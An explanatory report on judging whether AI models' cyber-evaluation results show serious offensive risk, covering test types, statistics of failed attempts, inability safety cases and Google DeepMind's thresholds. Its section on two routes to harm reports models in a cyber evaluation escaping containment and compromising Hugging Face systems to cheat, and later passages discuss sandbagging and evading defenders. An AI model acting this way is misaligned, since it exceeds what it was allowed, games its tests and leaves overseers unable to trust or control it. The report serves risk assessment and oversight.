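# Deciding whether an AI model's cyber evaluation results show a significant offensive risk

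## What cyber evaluations measure and what a release decision needs

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model does the work of an attacker: finding flaws in software, writing exploits (code or procedures that use a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control) and moving through a network once inside it. Developers run these tests before they release a new model, as do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a private testing laboratory that works with several developers. The results inform the decision to release the model, release it with safeguards, restrict who may use it, or hold it back. Several developers have written policies that name capability thresholds for this decision. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as automating attacks on well-defended systems, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards.

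GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, is a typical example of the difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the Elite band, which Irregular had predicted would be the hardest. The two models scored almost the same on separate tasks about evading defences, at 52% and 51%. Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". A hardened target is usually a system with up-to-date defences rather than a deliberately weak test system. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but the term must mean something stricter, because Astra successfully attacked an up-to-date phone. The number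 of solved challenges more than doubled and the hardest ones remained unsolved, but neither result measures how much damage someone could do with the model. A developer with results like these still has to decide before the release date whether the risk is significant.

### The kinds of test and what each leaves out

The simplest tests, such as CyberMetric and SecEval, are sets of multiple-choice questions about security that software can mark in minutes. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether it can act on a running system. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection that spans five categories of task, cautions that even current benchmarks may not directly reflect what security jobs demand.

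A capture-the-flag task (CTF) requires the model to act. The model must solve a self-contained hacking puzzle to recover a hidden string, so scoring is automatic and repeatable. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on from public CTFs because they lack realism, stay small, and hardly represent defensive monitoring. Public CTFs also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer separate them. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, a widely used set, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own private hard tasks, models stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn, though part of that rise came from better tools around the models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing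 existing tests* (2026), warned that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

Exploit-development benchmarks test real offensive work by giving the model a known flaw in real software to turn into a working attack. But the fix, and often a write-up, is public, so a model can succeed partly by reasoning and partly by recalling its training data, as Irregular explains in *FrontierCyber*. These benchmarks also leave out the search for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about.

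A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete an attack of many steps. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's report on an Anthropic model, states that AISI's ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling, and any penalty for actions that would set off an alert. AISI's later range Zero Energy added automated protection on the machines, but no security team answered the alerts, and the network had no real users or accumulated old systems, as Help Net Security noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

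Stealth may be the most important of these omissions, because a range without defenders gives a noisy attack and a quiet one the same score. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an AI defender to the network. The attacking agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but its port scans and password guessing raised large numbers of alerts, and the defender readily detected them. The experiments tested only one attacking model in a handful of scenarios, so they are weak evidence about other models. They suggest, however, that a score from a range without defenders can greatly overstate what the same model would achieve against an active defender.

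Expert-led work, in which specialists use a model to test systems that people actually use, is closer still to practice. In one project, AISI reported that a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data, for under £150 in computing costs. Such findings are hard to dismiss, but they are also hard to compare because they depend on which system the experts chose, when they tested it, and luck. Once the experts disclose a flaw, nobody can use it again as a clean test. Finding a flaw also doesn't show that an attack would work, since the vulnerable code may not run in the configuration that people deploy.

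Irregular built FrontierCyber, the suite with the 226 challenges, to get around this. It uses real systems with no planted flaws, and every model gets the same starting position and objective. The drawback is that Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is. Sol's success rates were 14% on Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard; Astra's were 63%, 30% and 39%. If the bands tracked difficulty closely, both models' rates would fall steadily from Easy to Hard. Irregular advises reading results across the whole suite for this reason, and the same caution applies to the zero in the Elite band.

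In trials with human users, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how far they get. The difference is called uplift, and no other kind of test directly measures how much a model helps an attacker. But these trials are slow. The largest one in this field ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and came out in May 2026, by which time newer models had surpassed the ones it tested.

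### Two routes to harm

A model can contribute to an attack because a person directs it to, or because the model itself goes beyond what its operators authorised. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, uses a July 2026 incident to show how both can happen at once. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. People had set the cyber task, but nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

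The same score is relevant to both misuse and unauthorised action, but the other evidence needed differs. For misuse, a developer needs to know who would have access and how reliably the safeguards refuse or detect harmful requests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI tested Astra on Zero Energy with its safeguards disabled, so the result shows what the model can do but doesn't establish what a member of the public could get it to do. For unauthorised action, the developer needs to know what the model does when nobody tells it to attack, and how strong its containment is. Limiting a release to vetted customers does little to reduce this second risk, since the July incident took place inside the developer's own testing.

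Misuse also differs in whether the model helps an attacker or replaces one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the large trial just mentioned, which AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. The trial gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges, and half of the people had access to AI models from 2025. Access generally had no statistically significant effect on completing a whole attack, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands itself. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human operators wrote plain prompts that used no real security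 knowledge, and they restarted processes that hung.

The comparison changes two things at once, since the models were newer than the chatbots the trial's participants had used and also worked as agents. It still shows a weakness in uplift trials as evidence of safety. They measure how much a model's advice improves a person's performance, and that improvement can stay small even as the model becomes able to do the job alone.

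A model can also cause harm without replacing human attackers. Irregular describes the GTG-1002 campaign, in which a skilled intrusion team used a model for reconnaissance, exploit development and data handling, while people chose the targets and checked the results. The model made mistakes, including reporting vulnerabilities that did not exist, but still increased the team's throughput.

### Whether a gain is real and whether it matters

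A difference between two models is statistically significant if it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra solved 38% of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 15%. If the challenges count as independent trials, the 23-point gap is nearly six times its standard error of about 4 points. The challenges are not fully independent, because Irregular combines a set of systems with a set of objectives, but the standard error would have to be about three times larger to put the gain in doubt. The one-point difference between the models on evasion tasks gives no reason to think that anything changed.

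Practical significance concerns whether the difference changes what attackers can do. The score does little to settle this, as two of Astra's successes show. The model found a memory flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that ran code on the server. An attacker would need only network access to use it. The model also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but the test setup had switched off the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines such code. Both results demonstrate skill, but an attacker using the browser exploit against an ordinary installation would still need a way out of the sandbox.

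Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains the general point in terms of "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, because experts are few and have more valuable targets, not because the company is well defended. On this view, a model can matter without full autonomy if it makes steady progress on the steps that used to require the rare expert. A modest gain on one bottleneck step may therefore matter much more than a jump from 94% to 100% on network-attack puzzles, which Astra also achieved over Sol.

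A gain can also be large enough to matter even when a trial is too small to detect it. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices with AI access completed the easiest attack 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, while the gain for technically trained participants was 5 points. An 18-point gain would be large in practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 70 to 120 novices in each group, depending on how many succeed unaided. This trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, counting all skill levels. "No significant uplift" was therefore close to the expected result even if the uplift was real, and a developer who reads it as "no uplift" is making a statistical error that has consequences for security.

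### What a failure allows one to conclude

Most arguments for releasing a model rely on what it failed to do, so the effect of repeated attempts on the chance of failure matters more than it would in ordinary benchmarking. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of single attempts. The chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.95¹² = 0.54, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one success. Testers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The same model on the same task can therefore be reported as 5% from single attempts or 46% as pass@12.

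The relevant figure depends on the attacker's position. Someone working offline on a copy of a program can make 60 attempts, which gives a 95% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 5% chance. The main constraint is then cost, so Irregular uses expected cost per success as a complementary measure. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $200. Someone inside a monitored network may get only one attempt, because a failed one raises the alarm, so the single-attempt success rate is more relevant. The 95% figure also assumes independent attempts at one task. A model that always solves one of twenty tasks and never solves the other nineteen also averages 5%, but its pass@12, the share of tasks solved at least once in 12 attempts, is still 5%.

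Now suppose the model fails all 10 of its attempts. With a true success rate of p, the chance of that outcome is (1 − p)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.26. At 95% confidence the tester can exclude success rates above 26% and no others. More attempts tighten the limit slowly:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
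| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AISI's CTF results for recent models are averages over five runs, so a zero on one task is weak evidence about a model's success rate on that task. Zeros on many tasks are stronger evidence about the average rate. Five failures on each of 20 tasks make 100 failures, which limit the average success rate to about 3%, though any one task could still have a much higher rate. Irregular's assessment gives neither the number of Elite challenges nor the number of attempts at each, so readers can't use it to calculate such a limit for Astra's zero in the Elite band.

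A modest improvement at each step of a long attack can take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing. If each of 32 steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in 0.90³² = 3% of attempts. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. That corresponds to about 96% per step in this simplified calculation, which ignores that steps differ in difficulty and that a model can often retry one. Because a record of complete failures gives little warning of such a jump, partial progress is a better warning sign. AISI's report includes the average number of steps completed, 22 of 32 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a score based on nine milestones along the same route.

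All of these limits hold only for the conditions of the test. The true success rate can change with elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger budgets revealed higher success rates, and Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Where a model fails also affects what the result shows. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range about industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the result is not evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

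Astra is the clearest example of how a failure can be overread. A reader could have taken Irregular's sentence about fully hardened targets to mean that the model cannot break into a hardened network. AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that the model had done so on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with layered defences and no planted route in. It succeeded in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The two findings are compatible because the tests did not share a definition of "hardened". Irregular tested devices and software, whereas AISI tested a network on which it had to leave one Windows protection switched off, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. A success can equally be overread. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that Zero Energy did not show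 that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### From score to decision

Every deployment judgement requires inferring a model's capability from its score, an attacker's gain from that capability, and the resulting harm from that gain, then using the estimated harm to make a decision. The evidence can fail at any of these steps, and a strong result at one does not make up for missing evidence at another.

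A score can misrepresent a model's capability if the model recalls published solutions, has too few attempts or is weakly elicited. Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews the main offensive benchmarks and concludes that they are not directly comparable, because they differ in their tasks, the tools around the model and the definition of success.

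To judge how much a model's capabilities would help an attacker, the developer has to specify the attacker. CSIS recommends stating what that attacker already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and what people still have to do. The aim is to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools, including other models. Marginal risk shrinks as competing models catch up. For example, AISI tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). It performed about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

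Whether an attacker's gain from a model leads to harm also depends on the defenders. In the passage Mathur quotes, AISI pointed out that an attacker using Astra would still have to obtain initial access and then avoid or outpace anyone monitoring the network. Defenders may have the same model and use it to find and fix flaws first. How much harm is too much is a separate question, and some statutes now set thresholds for it in deaths and in dollars of damage.

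The final step is to decide on release under uncertainty. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how firms model threats first and then design evaluations and safeguards around them. It calls for regular updates as the balance between attackers and defenders shifts. Many policies add an indicator threshold, a test result that suggests a model may be near or past a capability threshold. If a model scores below the indicator threshold, its developer may feel able to rule out the capability and argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Above it, developers usually say they "cannot rule out" the capability, which leaves open whether the model has it. New evidence also takes time to produce. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time the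 institute used it, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

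## The argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous

A developer that cites low test scores as a reason to release a model relies on an inability argument, the claim that the model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. Developers have mostly left the steps of this argument unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets them out for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and is already used in nuclear power, rail and aviation. The template concerns a hypothetical model and contains no scores, but it states what a developer has to assume to justify releasing a model because it failed a test.

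### From the top claim to a test result

The template's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not set the acceptable level of risk, and they avoid a numerical level because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which use existing techniques, and novel ones that AI might make possible. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline.

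For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced state. "Uplift" here means only that the model lets an attacker perform like someone from a higher tier. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. Each risk model then needs proxy tasks, which are testable tasks that stand in for the real ability.

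The template works through a branch in which the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical national infrastructure, for example a water or energy supplier. Two suites of CTFs stand in for finding and exploiting flaws. The pass mark is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who typically has one to three years of professional experience. Software grades the model's answers, and a human overseer may give it hints.

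| Level | Claim in this branch | Assumption linking it to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cyber risk | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, and novel ones pose no risk |
| Conventional attacks | The model gives attackers no uplift in any realistic setting | The developer has chosen the right risk models |
| Risk model | The model does not raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level against critical infrastructure | The proxy tasks and pass mark are adequate |
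| Proxy task | The model cannot find flaws at better than apprentice level | The test setting suits the risk model, and testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Result | The model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | A second reviewer found no errors |

Suppose the flaw-finding suite has 40 tasks, of which apprentices solve 14 (35%) and the model solves 10 (25%). The model has missed the pass mark, but at 95% confidence the testers can rule out only true success rates above about 39%, so the model may be as good as an apprentice. The apprentices' score adds more uncertainty because it is also an estimate, based on a sample of people.

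### Whether the risk models cover the ways to cause harm

The template defines uplift as a change of tier, so it leaves out attackers who get more done within their tier. For example, the skilled team behind the GTG-1002 campaign used a model to increase its throughput, which would not count as uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks. They also left out models that act autonomously, a possibility they called speculative in 2024 but that occurred in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

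The treatment of novel attacks is weaker still. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the standpoint of safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template supports the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence alone, without arguing why the evidence establishes the claim. The objection seems right, since monitoring and a shutdown plan show how a developer would respond to a novel attack, but not that the model can't enable one. Half of the top claim therefore doesn't rest on inability. The shutdown plan is also useless for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

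*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sketches what the missing argument might look like. In its illustration, the developer detects any new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days, and no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection. The paper also lists reasons to doubt this argument. Attackers try to avoid detection, and executives under pressure may not follow their own emergency plan. The historical premise also seems weak, because past attacks carried out without AI are poor evidence of how fast losses would grow with it.

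### Necessary and sufficient tasks

A model's failure on a test is evidence that the model is safe only if attackers need the tested ability to cause harm. For example, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, but someone who wants to extort a small company that runs old software doesn't need a model that can solve them. The ability to solve such challenges may be enough to cause serious harm without being necessary for it, so failure rules out little of the risk, even though success would be alarming.

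Easier tasks have the opposite problem. A model that can't recognise a flaw in a short piece of code can't carry out an attack that depends on it finding a new one. But a model that does recognise the flaw may still be unable to write the exploit, get into the network or avoid detection. Whether success is sufficient depends on who is using the model. CSIS compares attackers to climbers who start with different parts of the ladder already built. A criminal group that has exploit writers and a foothold in the target's network may lack only the flaw, in which case the model's success on the easy task completes the attack, but the same success may make no difference to a novice.

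A failed test can be much stronger evidence that a model is not dangerous on some tasks than on others. Barrett and colleagues discuss measuring the strength of evidence by how much it changes the probability of a claim. Suppose a developer starts out 80% confident that its model is not dangerous and, for simplicity, that harmless models always fail the test. If the task is much harder than anything an attacker needs, dangerous models will usually fail it too, say 90% of the time. A failure then raises the developer's confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 82%. If an attacker does need the task, dangerous models might fail it only 5% of the time, through bad luck or poor tools. A failure then raises confidence to 99%.

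Few tasks in cybersecurity are strictly necessary, because attackers can usually take another route. Under the template, failure on either of the two CTF suites should be enough to dismiss the risk model. That seems too generous, because an attacker who uses an already published flaw doesn't need to find one, so a model that fails the flaw-finding suite could still help with exploitation. The template also requires too little of proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues describe them as tasks on which performance correlates with the real ability, but the conclusion follows only if failure on the proxy implies that the risk model is of no concern.

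They suggest closing this gap with expert judgement and with experiments that measure how people from each tier perform, though they warn that volunteers may not have a real attacker's motivation or constraints. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on. Barrett and colleagues add that ordinary confirmation bias can lead honest evaluators to do the same.

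Failing the hardest tests becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve, because evaluators move on to harder tests once a model passes the easy ones. It was better evidence when the hardest tests were things that a beginner needs to do.

### Whether testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would

An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but a test gives only a lower bound, because testers may draw out less of the model's ability than an attacker could. This is called under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues say that how much effort testers should make depends on the attacker. Modest effort is enough if the risk model involves a novice, but testers should use the best known methods if it involves a state. Those methods include giving the model tools, building software around it that helps it plan, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on relevant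 examples until more effort brings little improvement.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop trying to improve a model's score, because some way of improving it will always remain. It cites Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on one cyber benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step.

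Even a small amount of computing can improve a model's results. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) worked on an open-weight model with eight hours of computing on one high-end chip and no outside help. They used repeated attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, training on the model's own successful solutions, and changes to the agent's workflow. Performance on one CTF set rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The test set had only 36 puzzles, all from a competition for high-school students, so the size of the gain may not carry over to serious attacks. Improvement by trial and error probably does carry over, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked. In the invented example above, a 40% relative gain would raise the model from 25% to 35%, the apprentices'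 score.

Published tests have often fallen short of the template's standard. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared what seven developers had reported. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described repeated attempts at cyber CTFs (30 and 12 per task) and tests of a version without safety training, and neither reported fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that omitting this fine-tuning leads companies to underestimate risk, and that only OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions, with limited evidence that it followed through. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-5 results were likely "lower bounds" (quoted in XBOW, 2025). XBOW, which builds automated security-testing agents and so has an interest in the point, reported that GPT-5 showed abilities on its platform that isolated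 tests had not revealed.

After release, attackers can keep improving their tools and spending more on computing for as long as they have access. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards for new techniques and setting the pass mark low enough to allow for later gains. They admit that watching leaderboards has limits, since some actors will hide their improvements and states may have private collections of vulnerabilities to train on. How low the pass mark should be is an open question. The developer of a closed model can retest it and tighten access when better tools appear, but the pass mark for an open-weight model has to allow for every later improvement.

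A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it. They proposed checking for it by fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability. This check can fail if the example solutions do not suit the way the model works. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) treats detection as an open problem and tests it with a game in which one team trains some models to underperform and another team examines them. In the July 2026 incident, the models cheated to score higher, which is the opposite of sandbagging, but evaluators can now hardly assume that a model does its best within the rules.

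### How much confidence the whole argument can carry

The template treats each claim as true or false, which Goemans and colleagues list among its limitations. Barrett and colleagues calculated what happens when the claims are only probable, using a fragment of the argument with seven parts that must all hold. The complete template has many more parts. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion falls to 48%. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and a case with several separate lines of evidence for the same claim would support more confidence in the conclusion.

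Barrett and colleagues also estimated the probability that each of eight objections from the template holds. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. These figures deserve little weight because they came from copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing assigned expert roles.

Feakins and colleagues object more fundamentally that developers who make an inability argument consider a model safe because testers found nothing wrong at the end. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights only confirm this. The comparison is fair, but it is less clear what developers should do about it. An aircraft engineer can explain why a wing will hold, whereas developers often can't predict from a model's training what it will be able to do, so they have to rely more on the final tests. Design choices such as removing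 dangerous material from the training data could reduce that reliance, but they are harder to make for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### What remains once models solve the tasks

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes inability arguments as good for systems with low enough capabilities, and states that confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

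He was roughly right about the branch that the template works through. The best models now solve most of Cybench, which Goemans and colleagues had suggested as a source for their proxy tasks. Operators needed no security expertise to use the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested, so a developer could hardly still claim that such a model gives a technical non-expert no uplift.

Narrower versions of this argument can still hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited zero-days in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. The paper also reports that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets, in coordinating an operation, and in operational security, which includes staying hidden. These limitations are some evidence that Sol could not run a long covert attack on a well-defended organisation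 by itself. They are much weaker evidence that it could not help a skilled team that does the coordinating and hiding itself, or that it could not attack one of the many organisations with poor defences.

A developer in this position needs another argument, usually that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved in the same direction. Its *Safety Cases* page lists a sketch for controlling an untrusted model in January 2025 and an example for safeguards against misuse that June. But AISI notes that a safeguards argument still has to include the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, since safeguards against malicious users don't stop the model itself from attacking. After the break-in at Hugging Face, that claim is also hard to make for the most capable models.

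## Google DeepMind's Gemini models and the early warning below the threshold

Google DeepMind has tested successive Gemini models on largely the same hacking tasks since early 2025. After each round, it used the scores, which it published, to argue inability, concluding that the model had not reached the capability threshold for cyberattacks. This was easy to argue for the first model, which by the official count solved none of the 12 hard tasks. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, and Google DeepMind based the same conclusion on a new, harder set of tasks.

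### Choosing tasks by what they would save an attacker

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues introduced the tasks in March 2025 in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They considered existing cyber evaluations ad hoc, because a high score on a hacking puzzle doesn't show which part of a real attack has become easier. Some steps of an attack, such as finding a zero-day, can take experts months, which keeps less skilled attackers away from sophisticated attacks. In the researchers' view, the main danger from AI is that it greatly reduces the effort such a step takes.

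To find those steps, they assembled a "basket" of typical attacks from incident databases, expert advice and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued. The basket includes phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, manipulating a website's database through its input fields, and zero-day attacks. They divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance through exploitation to the attacker's final objective. For each stage, they considered how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs, how easily the attacker can repeat the stage against many targets, and how far AI could reduce those requirements. Stages that hold attackers up are bottlenecks, such as collecting information about the victim in phishing or keeping the program hidden in a malware attack.

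Rodriguez and colleagues then worked with outside organisations to build 50 CTFs around the bottlenecks. They avoided public puzzles so that models could not have learned the solutions in training. Some tasks require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service, some to do a job without setting off a detection system, and some to reach an objective across a small simulated network. The set is less varied than 50 separate designs would be, because 18 of the tasks are variants of the other 32.

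The method also called for combining measures such as time saved into a "cost differential score" for each model. But the published results are mostly counts of solved tasks, so estimating an attacker's savings from them still required judgement.

### From 12 solved tasks to a verdict

The paper's test subject was Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental. In each attempt the model could run up to 30 commands.

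| Difficulty | What the task requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial ("strawman") | Following simple instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw in an unfamiliar, lightly defended setting | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two or more flaws | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Combining different kinds of insight; difficult even for experienced practitioners | 0 of 12 |

The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%) across all tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it "still lacks the skills necessary for real-world operations" and inferred that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one.

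There is good evidence that the model could not carry out a whole attack. If the attempts were spread evenly, each task had about 25, so the hard tasks together had about 300. With 300 failures, the average success rate on these tasks would be at most about 1% under the test conditions. The model's typical mistakes also support this conclusion. It often used wrong options for command-line tools, and the chance of making at least one such mistake grows with every step. It also fell back on generic strategies and sometimes kept trying small variations of one that had already failed.

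The count of zero may be wrong, however. The paper's list of tasks on which the model succeeded includes one marked Hard, with a success rate of 10%, so either the difficulty label or the count must be wrong. One more success would hardly change the conclusion about whole attacks, but later comparisons use this count as their baseline.

The claim that the model could not significantly assist an attacker has much less support. Every task tested the model alone, while an attacker with some training could correct a wrong command-line option in seconds. The model also solved 40% of the tasks on staying hidden and 30% of those on developing malware, though only 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues call the model "moderately effective at aiding attackers" in keeping their access undetected, and they conclude that current AI gives attackers greater speed, scale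 and throughput. Both statements are hard to reconcile with their verdict, unless help is "significant" only when it makes new kinds of attack possible.

The 40% figure overstates how well the model could hide in practice, because real attackers often don't know how the detection works. Against the simplest detection method, the model succeeded in 44% to 50% of attempts when it had full information about the detection, and in only 5% to 10% when it had none. A fairer summary of the experiment is that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not attack by itself, and that nobody had measured how much it helped a person.

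### What the two thresholds require of Google

Google applies such results through its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. Google DeepMind lists revisions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework's capability thresholds are called critical capability levels, and the relevant one here is Cyber Uplift Level 1.

Under the February 2025 version, a model reached this level if people could use it to "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and thereby achieve "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". For example, an attack that used to cost $1 million would have to cost $100,000 or less. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now defines the level as a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale." Uplift is measured relative to an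 attacker who has no generative AI.

The old definition at least contained a number, although the cost of an attack is hard to measure. The new one is closer to what people care about, since a large saving on an attack that nobody would launch does no harm. But it requires an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do, and Google gives no figure for "severe". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' policies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable. They found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

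The February 2025 version also had a separate autonomy level, for models that could drastically cut the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security. The current framework has no such level for cyberattacks, so it has no threshold specifically about poorly defended targets.

Google sets an alert threshold, its version of an indicator threshold, below the critical level. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a short document on the model's abilities and limits, explains that the alert is set far enough below the critical level that, if a model doesn't trigger it, Google can assume no model developed before the next regular tests will reach that level. This works only if models improve fairly smoothly. Once a model triggers the alert, Google can no longer make this assumption, because the next model might cross the critical level between tests.

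After an alert, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and form a response plan. Most plans centre on mitigations, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and protecting its parameters from theft. The alert doesn't require Google to delay or restrict a release. If the assessment finds that the model is below the critical level, the risk is acceptable under the framework. If the model's capabilities are also still far from that level, the response plan "may include updating the alert threshold".

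If a model reaches the critical level, Google must write a safety case before releasing it, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable. That body can consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, so Google could release a model at the critical level on the ground that it adds little risk beyond what those models already pose.

### Gemini 2.5 triggers the alert

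Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). For the first weeks after the launch, outsiders could not check the reasoning behind the model's release.

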